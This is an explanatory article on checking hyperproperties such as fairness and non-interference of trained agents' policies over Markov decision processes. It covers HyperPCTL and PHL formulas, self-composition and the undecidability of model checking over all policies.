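# Checking fairness, non-interference and other multi-run properties of trained agents

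## What is a multi-run property, and why can no single run reveal a violation?

A multi-run property, which computer scientists call a hyperproperty, is a requirement that relates several executions (runs) of a system to one another. Most requirements that engineers check are simpler. For example, if a robot must never hit a wall, one recorded run is enough to show that it did. Fairness, however, compares the treatment of two people, and secrecy compares what an outsider sees in two situations that differ only in the secret. The idea came from computer security in 1982, and researchers have since applied it to agents that learn their behaviour by trial and error.

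A lending agent, for example, reads a loan application, may ask for further documents, and then approves or refuses the loan. An applicant with an income of 38,000 and a small existing debt applies. The agent asks for two payslips and refuses the loan. This run is acceptable because the case is borderline and the lender's rules permit a refusal. A second applicant submits the same income, the same debt and equivalent payslips, and gets the loan. That run is also acceptable on its own. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares the two files and sees that the applicants differ only in sex.

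Now suppose an office assistant can read a confidential memo about whether the company is for sale. A journalist asks it to summarize last week's press releases. The assistant answers in two sentences if the company is for sale and in three if it isn't. Neither answer mentions a sale, so a reviewer who read either transcript would pass it. But a journalist who knows the pattern can learn the secret by counting sentences. In both cases, no single transcript shows the violation.

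### Sets of runs, and sets of sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave the definitions now in general use. A run is a sequence of states, such as the successive contents of a computer's memory. For convenience, every complete run is infinite, and a run that stops repeats its last state forever. A system is the non-empty set of all runs it can produce. An ordinary property is also a set of runs, the ones that a requirement permits. In one of their examples, a program may not write to the network after it has read from a file, so the property contains exactly the runs in which no such write occurs. A system T satisfies a property P when every run of T belongs to P, written T ⊆ P.

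A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. Each member is the complete set of runs of one system that the requirement allows, so a system whose set of runs is T satisfies a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H. Whether a system satisfies H can therefore depend on which runs occur together. Ordinary properties are a special case, because exactly the same systems satisfy a property P and the hyperproperty consisting of all subsets of P.

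Fairness needs the extra level because no set of permitted runs can express it. Let a be the run in which the lending agent refuses the first applicant, and b the run in which it approves the second. Neither a lender whose only possible run is a nor one whose only possible run is b treats anyone unequally. If fairness were an ordinary property P, both runs would therefore have to belong to P. But then {a, b} ⊆ P, so a lender that produces both runs would also count as fair, even though it discriminates. The same argument works for the assistant and its two summaries.

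An ordinary property and a hyperproperty can differ only slightly in wording. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service contract that promises a mean response time below one second. If the mean is taken within each execution, the promise is an ordinary property, because one slow execution breaks it. If the mean is taken over all executions, the promise is a hyperproperty, because a slow execution may be acceptable when the others are fast.

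### Non-interference as first defined

Before 1982, most formal accounts of computer security described access control, or which user may open which file. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) points out that such accounts describe a mechanism, so they offer no guidance where the mechanism is inadequate. He adds that it is easy to build systems that follow the letter of the rules but are plainly insecure.

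Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, left the mechanism out of the definition. They model a computer as a machine that accepts commands from users, changes its state, and shows each user some output. A group of users G does not interfere with another group G′ when the following equation holds for every sequence of commands w and every user u in G′:

output to u after w = output to u after w with all of G's commands deleted

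Say that Hana belongs to G and Lou to G′. In one run, Hana creates a file and Lou then asks whether the file exists. In another run, Hana does nothing and Lou asks the same question. If the machine answers yes in one run and no in the other, Hana has interfered with Lou. In a non-interfering machine, Lou gets the same answer whatever Hana does to the file. Rushby describes Lou's question as an experiment, in which an observer issues a command and looks at the output to learn about earlier commands. The machine is secure if no experiment can distinguish the full history from the history with the forbidden part removed.

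This requirement is so strict that real systems often need exceptions. For example, a login screen that responds differently to right and wrong passwords reveals something about the password. Goguen and Meseguer also state that their approach does not address breaches by inference, in which someone works out facts they are not authorised to know from information they are allowed to have.

A later variant, observational determinism, fits the assistant more closely. It requires that any two runs whose starting states look the same to a low-privilege observer continue to look the same to that observer. If the protected attribute takes the place of the secret, and the loan decision takes the place of what the observer sees, the requirement becomes a strict form of fairness. Income and debt are the public inputs, and they may influence the decision because the requirement compares only applicants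 with the same income and debt.

Two finite runs are enough to violate a requirement of this kind. They must begin alike for the observer and then differ in something the observer can see, because nothing that happens later can undo that difference. Security researchers call these requirements 2-safety properties. Clarkson and Schneider extend the notion to any fixed number k of runs. Their example is a system that has split a secret into k shares and can output one share per run. The outputs of k runs together reveal the secret, even though the outputs of k − 1 runs may be harmless.

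When two runs are enough to show a violation, we can also check for one by placing two copies of the system side by side, so that one state of the combined system is a pair of states. "The two visible outputs never differ" is then an ordinary property, which a single run of the combined system can violate. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk published this construction in 2004 as self-composition, and Clarkson and Schneider proved that k copies suffice for every requirement whose violations involve at most k finite runs.

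Some multi-run properties have no such compact refutation. Suppose the assistant answers under one secret and hangs forever under the other. It leaks information about the secret, but an observer cannot rule out after any finite wait that the answer is still coming. Generalised non-interference, a version for systems whose behaviour is not fully determined by their inputs, requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the visible events of the other. A pair of observed runs cannot refute this, because the third run may not have occurred yet.

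*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) extended the standard logics of verification, which can refer to only one run at a time, so that they could refer to several. In 2020 two groups independently extended probabilistic logics of this type to systems that combine chance with choices left open. One group, Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, published *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*. *HyPOLE* (2026) used hyperproperties to guide the training of several learning agents at once.

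### Decision processes and policies

A model of a learning agent has to represent chance and the choice of actions, which a bare set of runs does not. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over next states.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives a toy medical example with four states: the patient's initial condition, an intermediate condition, survival and death. Two treatments are available at the start. Treatment A leads to the intermediate condition with probability 0.7 and to survival with probability 0.3. Treatment B leads to the intermediate condition with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From the intermediate condition, the only treatment leads to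 survival with probability 0.8.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, unlike Goguen and Meseguer's "security policy", which is a requirement on a system. Verification papers usually call a policy a scheduler or a strategy. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function from the history so far to a probability distribution over the available actions. Two restrictions on that function matter throughout the subject.

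A policy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state, as with "Give treatment A to every new patient". A history-dependent policy can also depend on earlier events. A lender that refuses the next applicant after three approvals in a row has a history-dependent policy if the state holds only the current application. If the modeller adds a counter of recent approvals to the state, the same policy becomes memoryless.

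A policy is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action, and randomised otherwise. The policy "toss a fair coin to choose between A and B" is randomised but memoryless. A general policy may use both memory and randomness.

Fixing a policy leaves only chance to determine what happens, and the resulting model is called the induced Markov chain. The toy patient survives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 under "always A" and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 under "always B". The coin toss gives the average, 0.59. If the policy has memory, the chain's states must record that memory as well as the patient's condition, so with unbounded memory the chain can be infinite even though the MDP is finite.

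When an agent's decisions are partly random, a difference between two runs may be due to luck. Suppose the lending agent approves applicants of one sex with probability 0.7 and otherwise identical applicants of the other sex with probability 0.5. One approval and one refusal don't prove this disparity. Proving it requires comparing the two probabilities, each of which belongs to a whole collection of runs. Clarkson and Schneider's probabilistic non-interference, for example, requires every observable sequence of events to have the same probability from any two starting states that the observer cannot tell apart. In a system with finitely many states, a violation can still be shown with a finite set of finite runs, consisting of all the runs that together determine the two unequal probabilities.

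A model checker computes these probabilities from the chain, using an algorithm that covers all of the model's behaviour to decide whether it satisfies a formula. A typical query is whether the toy patient dies with probability at most 0.1 under "always A". The answer is no, because the probability is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. This figure is exact for the model as given, whereas testing would estimate it from a sample of patients.

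A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right yes or no answer. Whether a finite Markov chain reaches a given state with probability above one half is decidable, because an algorithm can compute the probability by solving a system of linear equations. Whether an arbitrary computer program ever halts is undecidable, because no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. Ábrahám and colleagues showed that checking probabilistic multi-run properties against all general policies of an MDP is also undecidable, but becomes decidable if the check covers only memoryless deterministic policies.

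### Where a trained network fits in

In this framework the environment is the MDP and the trained network is one policy for it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes this setup for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A neural network maps states to actions, and once deployed it induces a probability distribution over sequences of states and actions. The survey covers safety (no collision), robustness (no harmful change of action under sensor noise) and reachability (the task gets done). None of these requirements compares two people or two secrets.

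Gross's full case study replaces the toy patient with a model of intensive care built from about 17,000 patient records. The network takes 47 clinical features as input and outputs a treatment. Gross's software builds a Markov chain containing only the states reachable from the initial state under the network's choices, then analyzes it with Storm, a widely used model checker. The analysis showed that the network relied mainly on earlier doses and much less on the patient's changing condition. The policy is still memoryless because the current state includes the earlier doses.

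A language model can fill the same role. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, turn each state of a small task, such as a taxi's position and remaining fuel, into a written prompt and read an action from the reply. They fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply, which makes the model a memoryless deterministic policy. With ordinary sampling, the policy would be randomised, and if the prompt included the earlier conversation, the policy would depend on history.

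### Fairness between people and fair scheduling

In older verification work, "fairness" often refers to scheduling. When several processes share a processor, a fair scheduler does not neglect any of them for ever. Starvation freedom, a related requirement, demands that a system make progress infinitely often. Clarkson and Schneider class it as an ordinary property of single runs. One infinite run in which a process waits for ever violates it, without any comparison to other runs. Fairness between people who differ only in a protected attribute is a different requirement, so a tool that supports "fairness assumptions" in the scheduling sense does not necessarily check for discrimination.

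Fairness between processes can also be a comparison of probabilities, much like fairness between applicants. Gerlach and colleagues study a protocol by Israeli and Jalfon in which processes in a ring pass tokens to a random neighbour, and tokens that meet merge into one. The traditional requirement is that exactly one token remains in the end. The protocol satisfies this with probability 1, but so does a faulty version in which the last process never passes a token on and so ends up holding the only token for good. To expose the fault, Gerlach and colleagues check whether neighbouring processes have equal probabilities of holding a token infinitely often. The original protocol passes this test and the faulty one fails.

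### All policies, or the one that training produced

Checking an agent for a multi-run property can mean either checking every policy that the MDP allows or checking the single policy that a training run produced.

In a small example by Ábrahám and colleagues, a trained agent can meet a secrecy requirement that does not hold for every policy. An MDP has two starting states that differ in a secret number h, and an outsider sees only a public number l. The probabilities of the values of l depend on h under action α but not under action β. An attacker who can make the system take α every time can therefore learn from the frequencies of l whether h is positive. If training has produced the policy "always β", the agent leaks nothing.

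If a property holds for every policy in a class, it holds for the trained policy, as long as that policy belongs to the class. A guarantee for memoryless deterministic policies does not automatically extend to an agent that samples its actions. If some policy in the class violates the property, the trained agent may still satisfy it, as the example shows. Verifying the trained agent does not guarantee that the policy will still satisfy the property after retraining.

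A multi-run property has to be checked separately for each policy, using all the runs that policy produces and no others. Pooling the runs of all policies into one set can hide a violation. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The pooled runs satisfy the requirement that the possible outputs not depend on the secret, since both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. But a version of the system that always outputs the secret bit violates the requirement completely. This cannot happen with an ordinary property, because removing runs from a set that satisfies the property leaves a set that still satisfies it.

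Which of the two problems matters depends on who makes the open choices and whether training is over. If an outsider makes them, such as someone who selects queries to a database of private records, the designer cannot control them and needs the answer for all policies. A designer who wants a guarantee before training begins also needs the answer for all policies. If the agent makes the choices and training is over, the other policies are hypothetical, and the lender's regulator will want to know about the network now in use.

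## How are fairness and non-interference written as formulas over an MDP?

To check a multi-run property of an MDP, a model checker needs a formula that specifies which policies the property covers, which starting states to compare, and which probabilities must agree. The two main logics for writing such formulas are HyperPCTL and PHL.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a standard logic for statements such as "from this state, the system fails with probability at most 0.1", but it cannot relate probabilities from two different starting states. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) extends PCTL to do this for Markov chains by giving each starting state a name that the rest of the formula can use. In 2020, Ábrahám and colleagues extended the logic to MDPs by adding names for policies.

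### A fairness formula, symbol by symbol

Suppose a lending MDP has four states: applicant A's file, applicant B's file, "granted" and "refused". A and B have the same income and debt and differ only in sex. For each file, the lender can choose "approve" or "review". "Approve" grants the loan with probability 0.9, because a late identity check sometimes fails. "Review" sends the file to a loan officer and grants the loan with probability 0.6. A run that reaches "granted" or "refused" stays there.

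Suppose the lender tolerates a gap of 0.05 between the two applicants' chances. The requirement that every policy stay within this tolerance is:

∀σ. ∀s(σ). ∀s′(σ). (A(s) ∧ B(s′)) → |P(◇granted(s)) − P(◇granted(s′))| ≤ 0.05

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ∀σ means "for every policy σ".
- ∀s(σ) means "for every state s of the Markov chain that σ induces", and ∀s′(σ) does the same for a second state s′. A run starts from each of these states, and both runs follow σ.
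- A(s) ∧ B(s′) → means "if s is A's file and s′ is B's file, then".
- P(◇granted(s)) is the probability that the run from s eventually reaches "granted". The symbol ◇ means "eventually".
- The bars and the number mean that the two probabilities differ by at most 0.05. They are shorthand for two inequalities, one in each direction, because HyperPCTL's arithmetic consists of addition, subtraction and multiplication.

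In words, the formula is "For every policy, if one run starts with A's file and another with B's, their chances of ending in a loan differ by at most 0.05."

The condition about A and B is needed because a state quantifier ranges over every state of the model, including the final ones. Without it, the formula would also compare "granted" with "refused". Their probabilities of reaching "granted" are 1 and 0, so it would be false for every lender.

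A deterministic policy picks one action for each file, which gives four policies:

| Action for A | Action for B | A's chance | B's chance | Gap | Within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | yes |
| approve | review | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | no |
| review | approve | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | no |
| review | review | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | yes |

The "all policies" formula is false, and approving A while reviewing B is a counterexample. The "some policy" version replaces ∀σ with ∃σ, "there is a policy σ such that":

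∃σ. ∀s(σ). ∀s′(σ). (A(s) ∧ B(s′)) → |P(◇granted(s)) − P(◇granted(s′))| ≤ 0.05

This formula is true because a policy that approves both applicants satisfies its condition. To judge a particular trained lender, a checker replaces σ with that lender's policy and drops the policy quantifier.

Reviewing both applicants is also a witness, although it refuses four applicants in ten. A designer who wants a higher rate of granted loans as well as fairness can add the condition P(◇granted(s)) ≥ 0.8 to the right-hand side of the "some policy" formula. Approving both is then the only deterministic policy that satisfies the formula.

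Allowing randomised policies does not change either answer here. If a policy approves A with probability p and B with probability q, and otherwise reviews them, A's and B's chances are 0.6 + 0.3p and 0.6 + 0.3q respectively. The gap is 0.3 × |p − q|, which is within the tolerance when p and q differ by at most 1/6. Allowing policies with memory makes no difference either, because each run contains only one decision.

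### Copies of the model side by side

The exact meaning of a HyperPCTL formula comes from self-composition. Dobe, Ábrahám and colleagues (2022), in *Model Checking Hyperproperties for Markov Decision Processes*, describe each state quantifier as the start of a new "experiment". For the lending formula, the evaluation goes as follows:

1. Choose a policy σ, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain.
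2. For the quantifier ∀s(σ), start one copy of this chain in state s.
3. For the quantifier ∀s′(σ), start another copy beside it in state s′. Number the labels, so that "granted" in copy 1 and "granted" in copy 2 stay distinct.
4. Evaluate the rest of the formula on the combined chain, whose states are pairs.

All copies take their steps at the same time and cannot influence one another, so the probability of a joint step is the product of the separate probabilities. If the policy approves A and reviews B, the pair of files leads to four possible pairs of outcomes:

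| | B granted | B refused |
|---|---|---|
| A granted | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| A refused | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |

P(◇granted(s)) is the sum of the top row, 0.9, and P(◇granted(s′)) is the sum of the left column, 0.6.

A formula with n state quantifiers needs n copies of the chain. If the chain has k states, the copies have kⁿ possible combinations of states. The lending model has 4² = 16 pairs, and a formula that compared three applicants would involve 4³ = 64 triples. A model with 1,000 states has a million pairs and a billion triples. These figures are upper limits, since many combinations may be unreachable. For example, the lending model can reach only the four pairs of outcomes from the pair of files.

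### A secrecy formula

The secrecy example of Ábrahám and colleagues, in which action α leaks the secret number h and action β does not, has the same form. The public number l ends up as 1 or 2. Dobe and colleagues give the probabilities. Action α splits them between the two public values as 3/4 and 1/4 if h is positive, and as 2/3 and 1/3 if it is not. Action β gives each value probability 1/2 in both cases. The requirement that no policy leak the secret is:

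∀σ. ∀s(σ). ∀s′(σ). ((h>0)(s) ∧ (h≤0)(s′)) → P(◇(l=1)(s)) = P(◇(l=1)(s′))

It is enough to compare the probabilities of l = 1, because those of l = 1 and l = 2 add up to one. There are again four deterministic policies:

| Action if h > 0 | Action if h ≤ 0 | Split of l if h > 0 | Split of l if h ≤ 0 | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | α | 3/4 and 1/4 | 2/3 and 1/3 | no |
| α | β | 3/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 1/2 | no |
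| β | α | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | no |
| β | β | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | yes |

The "all policies" formula is false. The "some policy" version is true, and "always β" is its only deterministic witness.

The policy "always α" takes the same action in both starting states, but it still leaks the secret because the environment's response to that action depends on h. In the lending model, treating both files alike was enough for fairness because each action had the same effect on both. In general, therefore, inspecting a policy's actions is not enough to show that it is fair or that it doesn't leak a secret.

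Requiring exactly equal probabilities is sometimes too strict, so a formula can instead allow a limited information leak. Dobe and colleagues give the example of a survey about an embarrassing activity. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The probability of answering "yes" is 0.75 for someone who did the activity and 0.25 for someone who did not. The answer therefore leaks some information, which makes a formula requiring equal probabilities false, but a formula that lets one probability be up to three times the other is true. This is a case of differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result.

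### One shared policy or two separate ones

In the formulas so far, both runs follow the same policy. Ábrahám and colleagues use this form for scheduler-specific observational determinism, a secrecy requirement on programs with several threads. A scheduler decides which thread runs next, and an attacker may be able to influence the scheduler. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour describe a program in which one thread counts a secret number down to zero and then sets the public variable l to 2, while another thread sets l to 1. The later assignment overwrites the earlier one, so if the scheduler picks threads at random, a larger secret makes a final value of 2 more likely.

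The requirement is that, under any scheduler, two starting states that differ in the secret lead to each public result with equal probability:

∀σ. ∀s(σ). ∀s′(σ). (h(s) ⊕ h(s′)) → ⋀ₗ (P(◇l(s)) = P(◇l(s′)))

Here the label h represents the secret, and ⊕ means that exactly one of the two states has it. The symbol ⋀ₗ means that the equality holds for every public label l in a chosen set. The state quantifiers range over all states, so a modeller may also have to add a label such as "init" to exclude intermediate states from the comparison.

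A single shared policy is the right choice for a lender that applies one rule to everyone. But in some models the secret itself enters through the policy's choices. Ábrahám and colleagues model a careless implementation of RSA encryption in which each key bit equal to 1 costs extra computing time. An attacker's thread counts upwards until the encryption finishes, so the final count carries information about the key. In the MDP, the choice of actions represents the key bits, which means that two keys correspond to two policies. The formula therefore has two policy quantifiers:

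∀σ₁. ∀σ₂. ∀s(σ₁). ∀s′(σ₂). (init(s) ∧ init(s′)) → ⋀ⱼ (P(◇(count=j)(s)) = P(◇(count=j)(s′)))

If both runs start in the same state, replacing σ₁ and σ₂ with one shared policy makes a formula of this kind trivially true, because both sides of the comparison are then the same number. Gerlach and colleagues study a robot that crosses a grid along a fixed route while a janitor moves around and may block it. They require the robot's chance of arriving to be almost the same whatever the janitor does. In one version, the janitor starts where it can always stop the robot, so the requirement is false. The formula can detect this only if it compares two janitor policies.

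Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* that, if the runs start in different states, one policy with memory can achieve the same probabilities of reaching given states as two separate policies. It remembers where the run began and follows the corresponding policy from there.

A shared memoryless policy cannot always do this. If both applicants' files pass through the same anonymous state before the lender decides, a memoryless policy must treat them alike, while a policy with memory can discriminate based on whose file it was.

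A HyperPCTL formula always fixes the policies before the starting states, so it cannot begin with "for every state there is a policy". Ábrahám and colleagues note that the opposite order would also make sense, for example when users provide the inputs and can adapt them to what they observe in the other runs.

### PHL and its quantifiers over runs

Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020) independently developed Probabilistic Hyper Logic (PHL) in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*. PHL formulas can also quantify over policies, but they quantify over individual runs rather than starting states. The expression ∀π:σ means "for every run π that is possible under policy σ".

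The quantifier ∀π:σ ranges over runs regardless of their probability, so a run with probability one in a million can make the statement false. HyperPCTL's ∀s(σ) instead ranges over states, and the formula then refers to the probabilities of events over all the runs that start from the chosen state.

Quantifiers over runs are useful for stating which policies a formula should compare. In the following non-interference formula, the policy stands for an environment that supplies a public input l and a secret input at every step:

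∀σ. ∀σ′. (∀π:σ. ∀π′:σ′. □(l(π) ↔ l(π′))) → P(◇terminate(σ)) = P(◇terminate(σ′))

The symbol □ means "at every step", and ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. The part in brackets selects pairs of policies whose public inputs always agree. The system must terminate with the same probability under both policies in each pair, no matter how their secret inputs differ. The secret can therefore be a sequence of inputs, whereas in the HyperPCTL formulas above it is part of the starting state.

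Dimitrova and colleagues apply the same pattern to two robots in a warehouse, where a policy is a joint plan for both robots. For every pair of joint plans in which robot 1 makes the same moves, the formula requires robot 1's chance of reaching its goal to differ by at most ε. A single inequality is enough because the formula covers every pair of plans in both orders.

In PHL, all copies of the model begin in the same state, so to express the lending example, a modeller can add a new starting state in which the policy's first action submits either A's file or B's. The formula then compares policies that submit A's file with policies that submit B's. As before, the property holds for some policies but not all.

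The two logics also differ in what they allow inside the probability operator P. In PHL, P can contain any formula of linear temporal logic, the standard language for properties of single runs, so PHL can express "infinitely often" directly. PHL does not allow one P inside another, and Dimitrova and colleagues report that none of their examples needed this nesting. In HyperPCTL, each P contains only one temporal operator, such as "next" or "until", but one P can contain another.

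### Final probabilities and step-by-step comparison

Scheduler-specific observational determinism compares the probabilities of ever reaching each public result, so it can miss a leak through timing. In an example by Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, a Markov chain reaches a state labelled a with probability 0.44 from either of two starting states. The first leads there in one step with probability 0.4 and by a detour with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The second leads there in one step with probability 0.3 and by a detour with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. An observer who times many runs can still tell the starting states apart, because the label appears after one step more often from the first.

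Ábrahám and colleagues therefore also give a stricter, stepwise version of the requirement:

∀σ. ∀s(σ). ∀s′(σ). (h(s) ⊕ h(s′)) → P(□ ⋀ₗ (P(○l(s)) = P(○l(s′)))) = 1

The symbol ○ means "at the next step". The inner equality compares the two copies' chances of showing the public label l at the next step. The outer part requires this equality to hold at every step, with probability 1, while the copies run side by side. The chain with the two totals of 0.44 would fail this kind of comparison at once, because 0.4 and 0.3 differ.

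But the stepwise comparison can also reject a system that leaks nothing. Suppose two copies of the MDP with the secret h follow the policy "always β", each from a different starting state. After one step, one copy may show l = 1 and the other l = 2 by chance. Each copy then keeps its value forever, so their probabilities of showing l = 1 at the next step are 1 and 0. The copies end up with different values half the time, so the equality holds throughout with probability 1/2 instead of 1. The lending policy that approves both applicants has the same problem. The two outcomes match with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and otherwise only one applicant has the loan.

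Dobe and colleagues describe a related difficulty. In their example, two Markov chains produce the same visible sequences with the same probabilities, but the stepwise formula for non-interference still fails because two states that look alike to the observer have different next-step probabilities. Dobe and colleagues suggest that the logic would need a way to pause one run while the other advances.

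Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, point out another limitation. The usual HyperPCTL formula for probabilistic non-interference protects only a secret in the starting state. An office assistant that receives a new confidential memo every day could satisfy it and still reveal the later memos. The original definition of probabilistic non-interference also covers secrets that arrive during the run. Carelli and Finkbeiner write it for Markov chains in a new logic with conditional probabilities:

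P(□(P(○o | [h, l, o]) = P(○o | [l, o]))) = 1

Here h is the secret input, l is the public input, and o is the public output. The vertical bar means "given", and the square brackets refer to the history so far. The formula requires that the secret history never improve a prediction of the next output for someone who already knows the public history.

This definition also avoids the false alarm about "always β", because once an observer has seen l = 1, the next value of l is certain to be 1 whatever h was.

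Comparing final probabilities usually takes less computation than comparing runs step by step. P(◇granted(s)) refers to only one run, so once the policy is known, a checker can compute this probability on the original model, do the same for the other applicant, and subtract. In the lending example, it needs only the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, not the table of joint outcomes. Gerlach and colleagues give this as a key reason why relational properties, which compare only weighted sums of such probabilities, are easier to check than multi-run properties in general.

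A requirement such as "at every step, either both runs are in a given state or neither is" depends on which states the two runs are in at the same time. Gerlach and colleagues note that checking it requires self-composition even when the policies are fixed. For a model with 1,000 states, comparing final probabilities takes two calculations on 1,000 states each, while the step-by-step comparison may involve a million pairs of states.

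Deadlines can detect some timing leaks with less computation. HyperPCTL has an "until" operator with a deadline, so a formula can require that two runs have the same probability of reaching a result within one step, within two steps, and so on. Each probability concerns only one run, so for a known policy a checker can compute it without pairing states. In the example where both totals are 0.44, a one-step deadline exposes the difference between 0.4 and 0.3.

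## Why can no algorithm check these properties over all policies?

A finite MDP has infinitely many general policies, because a policy can use any amount of history and any probabilities. No algorithm can try them all. For a bound on a single probability, checking a finite set of simple policies is enough. But multi-run formulas can express requirements for which no such set is enough. Two proofs published in 2020 show that model checking is undecidable for HyperPCTL and for PHL.

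### Why a bound on one probability is decidable

Suppose a hospital requires that the toy sepsis patient's probability of death be at most 0.7 under every policy. "Always A" gives a probability of 0.14, and "always B" gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. A policy that randomises between the treatments gives a value between these two. The worst case, 0.68, is below 0.7, so the requirement holds for all policies.

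The same reasoning works for any finite MDP. As Ábrahám and colleagues explain, some memoryless deterministic policy attains the highest probability of reaching a target, and another attains the lowest. An MDP with ten states and two actions per state has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memoryless deterministic policies, so a checker could compute the probability for each and compare the highest and lowest with the bound. This is why model checking PCTL is decidable for MDPs.

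### A probability of exactly one half

A HyperPCTL formula can also exclude one exact value:

∀σ. ∀s(σ). init(s) → (P(◇goal(s)) < 0.5 ∨ P(◇goal(s)) > 0.5)

The symbol ∨ means "or". The formula is false if some policy reaches the goal with probability exactly 0.5. PCTL has no equivalent, because it applies each bound to all policies separately. Its version would be true only if every policy stayed below 0.5 or every policy stayed above it, so the largest and smallest probabilities are enough to check it. The HyperPCTL formula also depends on whether some policy between those extremes attains exactly 0.5. The same difficulty arises when a designer wants a policy that gives two applicants equal chances. The difference between the chances must be exactly zero, which may be neither its largest nor its smallest possible value.

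Ábrahám and colleagues use a two-state MDP to show that simple policies can miss the values in between. In the first state, action α always leads to the goal, and action β always leads back to the first state. The probability of reaching the goal depends on the kind of policy:

- A memoryless deterministic policy takes α every time or β every time, so the probability is 1 or 0.
- A memoryless randomised policy takes α with some probability p at every step. If p is positive, the probability of still being in the first state after n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. The policy therefore reaches the goal with probability 1, even if p is only 0.01.
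- A deterministic policy with memory can delay α, but it produces only one run, which either reaches the goal or doesn't. The probability is again 1 or 0.
- A policy with both memory and randomness can toss a fair coin at the first step, take α on heads, and take β forever on tails. It reaches the goal with probability 0.5.

The formula is therefore false, but a search through the memoryless policies would not find the counterexample.

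This example shows that checking simple policies is not enough, but it does not prove undecidability. In any finite MDP, a policy can toss a biased coin at the start and then follow either the best or the worst policy for reaching the goal. Adjusting the bias gives every probability between the two extremes. An algorithm can therefore decide whether some general policy reaches the goal with probability 0.5 by checking whether 0.5 lies between the extremes. Gerlach and colleagues build on this idea to check many comparisons between separately computed probabilities, often in polynomial time. The undecidability proofs rely on the two logics' stronger ability to compare runs step by step.

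### A device with no battery gauge

Both groups start from a known undecidable problem about probabilistic Büchi automata. *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2009) describes such an automaton as a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence of letters, called a word, and moves at random to a new state after each letter. Some states are marked as accepting. The automaton accepts a word if, with positive probability, it visits accepting states infinitely often while reading it.

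For example, consider a device that is empty, full or broken, and a word made of the letters "charge" and "use". Charging an empty device fills it with probability 1/2, and charging a full one changes nothing. Using a full device empties it, and using an empty one breaks it permanently. The device starts empty, and "empty" is the only accepting state. An accepted word must therefore contain "use" infinitely often and have a positive probability of never breaking the device.

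An operator who could see a gauge would charge the device until it was full before each use, and it would never break. But a word is fixed in advance, so it cannot depend on the gauge. If the word contains ten charges before each use, each round succeeds with probability 1023/1024. The device then survives 1,000 rounds with probability about 0.38, and its chance of surviving forever is zero, as it is for any other fixed number of charges. If the word instead contains two charges before the first use, three before the second, four before the third and so on, the probability of surviving forever is 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …, or about 0.58. The automaton accepts this word, which never settles into a repeating pattern.

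The emptiness problem is to decide whether a given automaton accepts any word. The answer is easy to find for this device, but no algorithm finds it for every automaton. *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (2017) relates this problem to one about finite words by adding a letter to an automaton that reads finite words. If the automaton is in an accepting state, the new letter restarts it; otherwise, the letter ruins the run. The letter "use" plays this role for the device. The new automaton accepts some infinite word exactly when the old one accepts finite words with probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. Deciding whether such finite words exist is undecidable, so the emptiness problem is too.

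Small changes to the acceptance condition make the emptiness problem decidable. According to *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (2011), an algorithm exists if the automaton only has to reach an accepting state once with positive probability, and also if it must visit accepting states infinitely often with probability 1.

### How a formula makes a policy blind

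An automaton of this kind is like an MDP whose actions are the letters, except that an MDP policy can choose its action based on the current state, as the operator with the gauge does. To encode the emptiness problem, a formula has to rule out policies that use the current state. Multi-run formulas can do this by requiring all runs to contain the same letters.

Dimitrova and colleagues carry out the reduction for PHL as follows:

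1. Turn the automaton into an MDP whose states record the automaton's state and the last letter.
2. Let the policy choose the next letter, and copy the automaton's transition probabilities.
3. Label the accepting states f, and check this formula:

∃σ. (∃π:σ. ∀π′:σ. □ ⋀ₐ (a(π) ↔ a(π′))) ∧ P(□◇f(σ)) > 0

The bracketed part means that some run has the same letter at every step as every other run under the policy. Such a policy is "blind", meaning its choices do not depend on the automaton's random moves. The gauge-watching policy fails this condition because one run may have one charge before the first use and another may have three. The last part of the formula means that the run visits accepting states infinitely often with positive probability.

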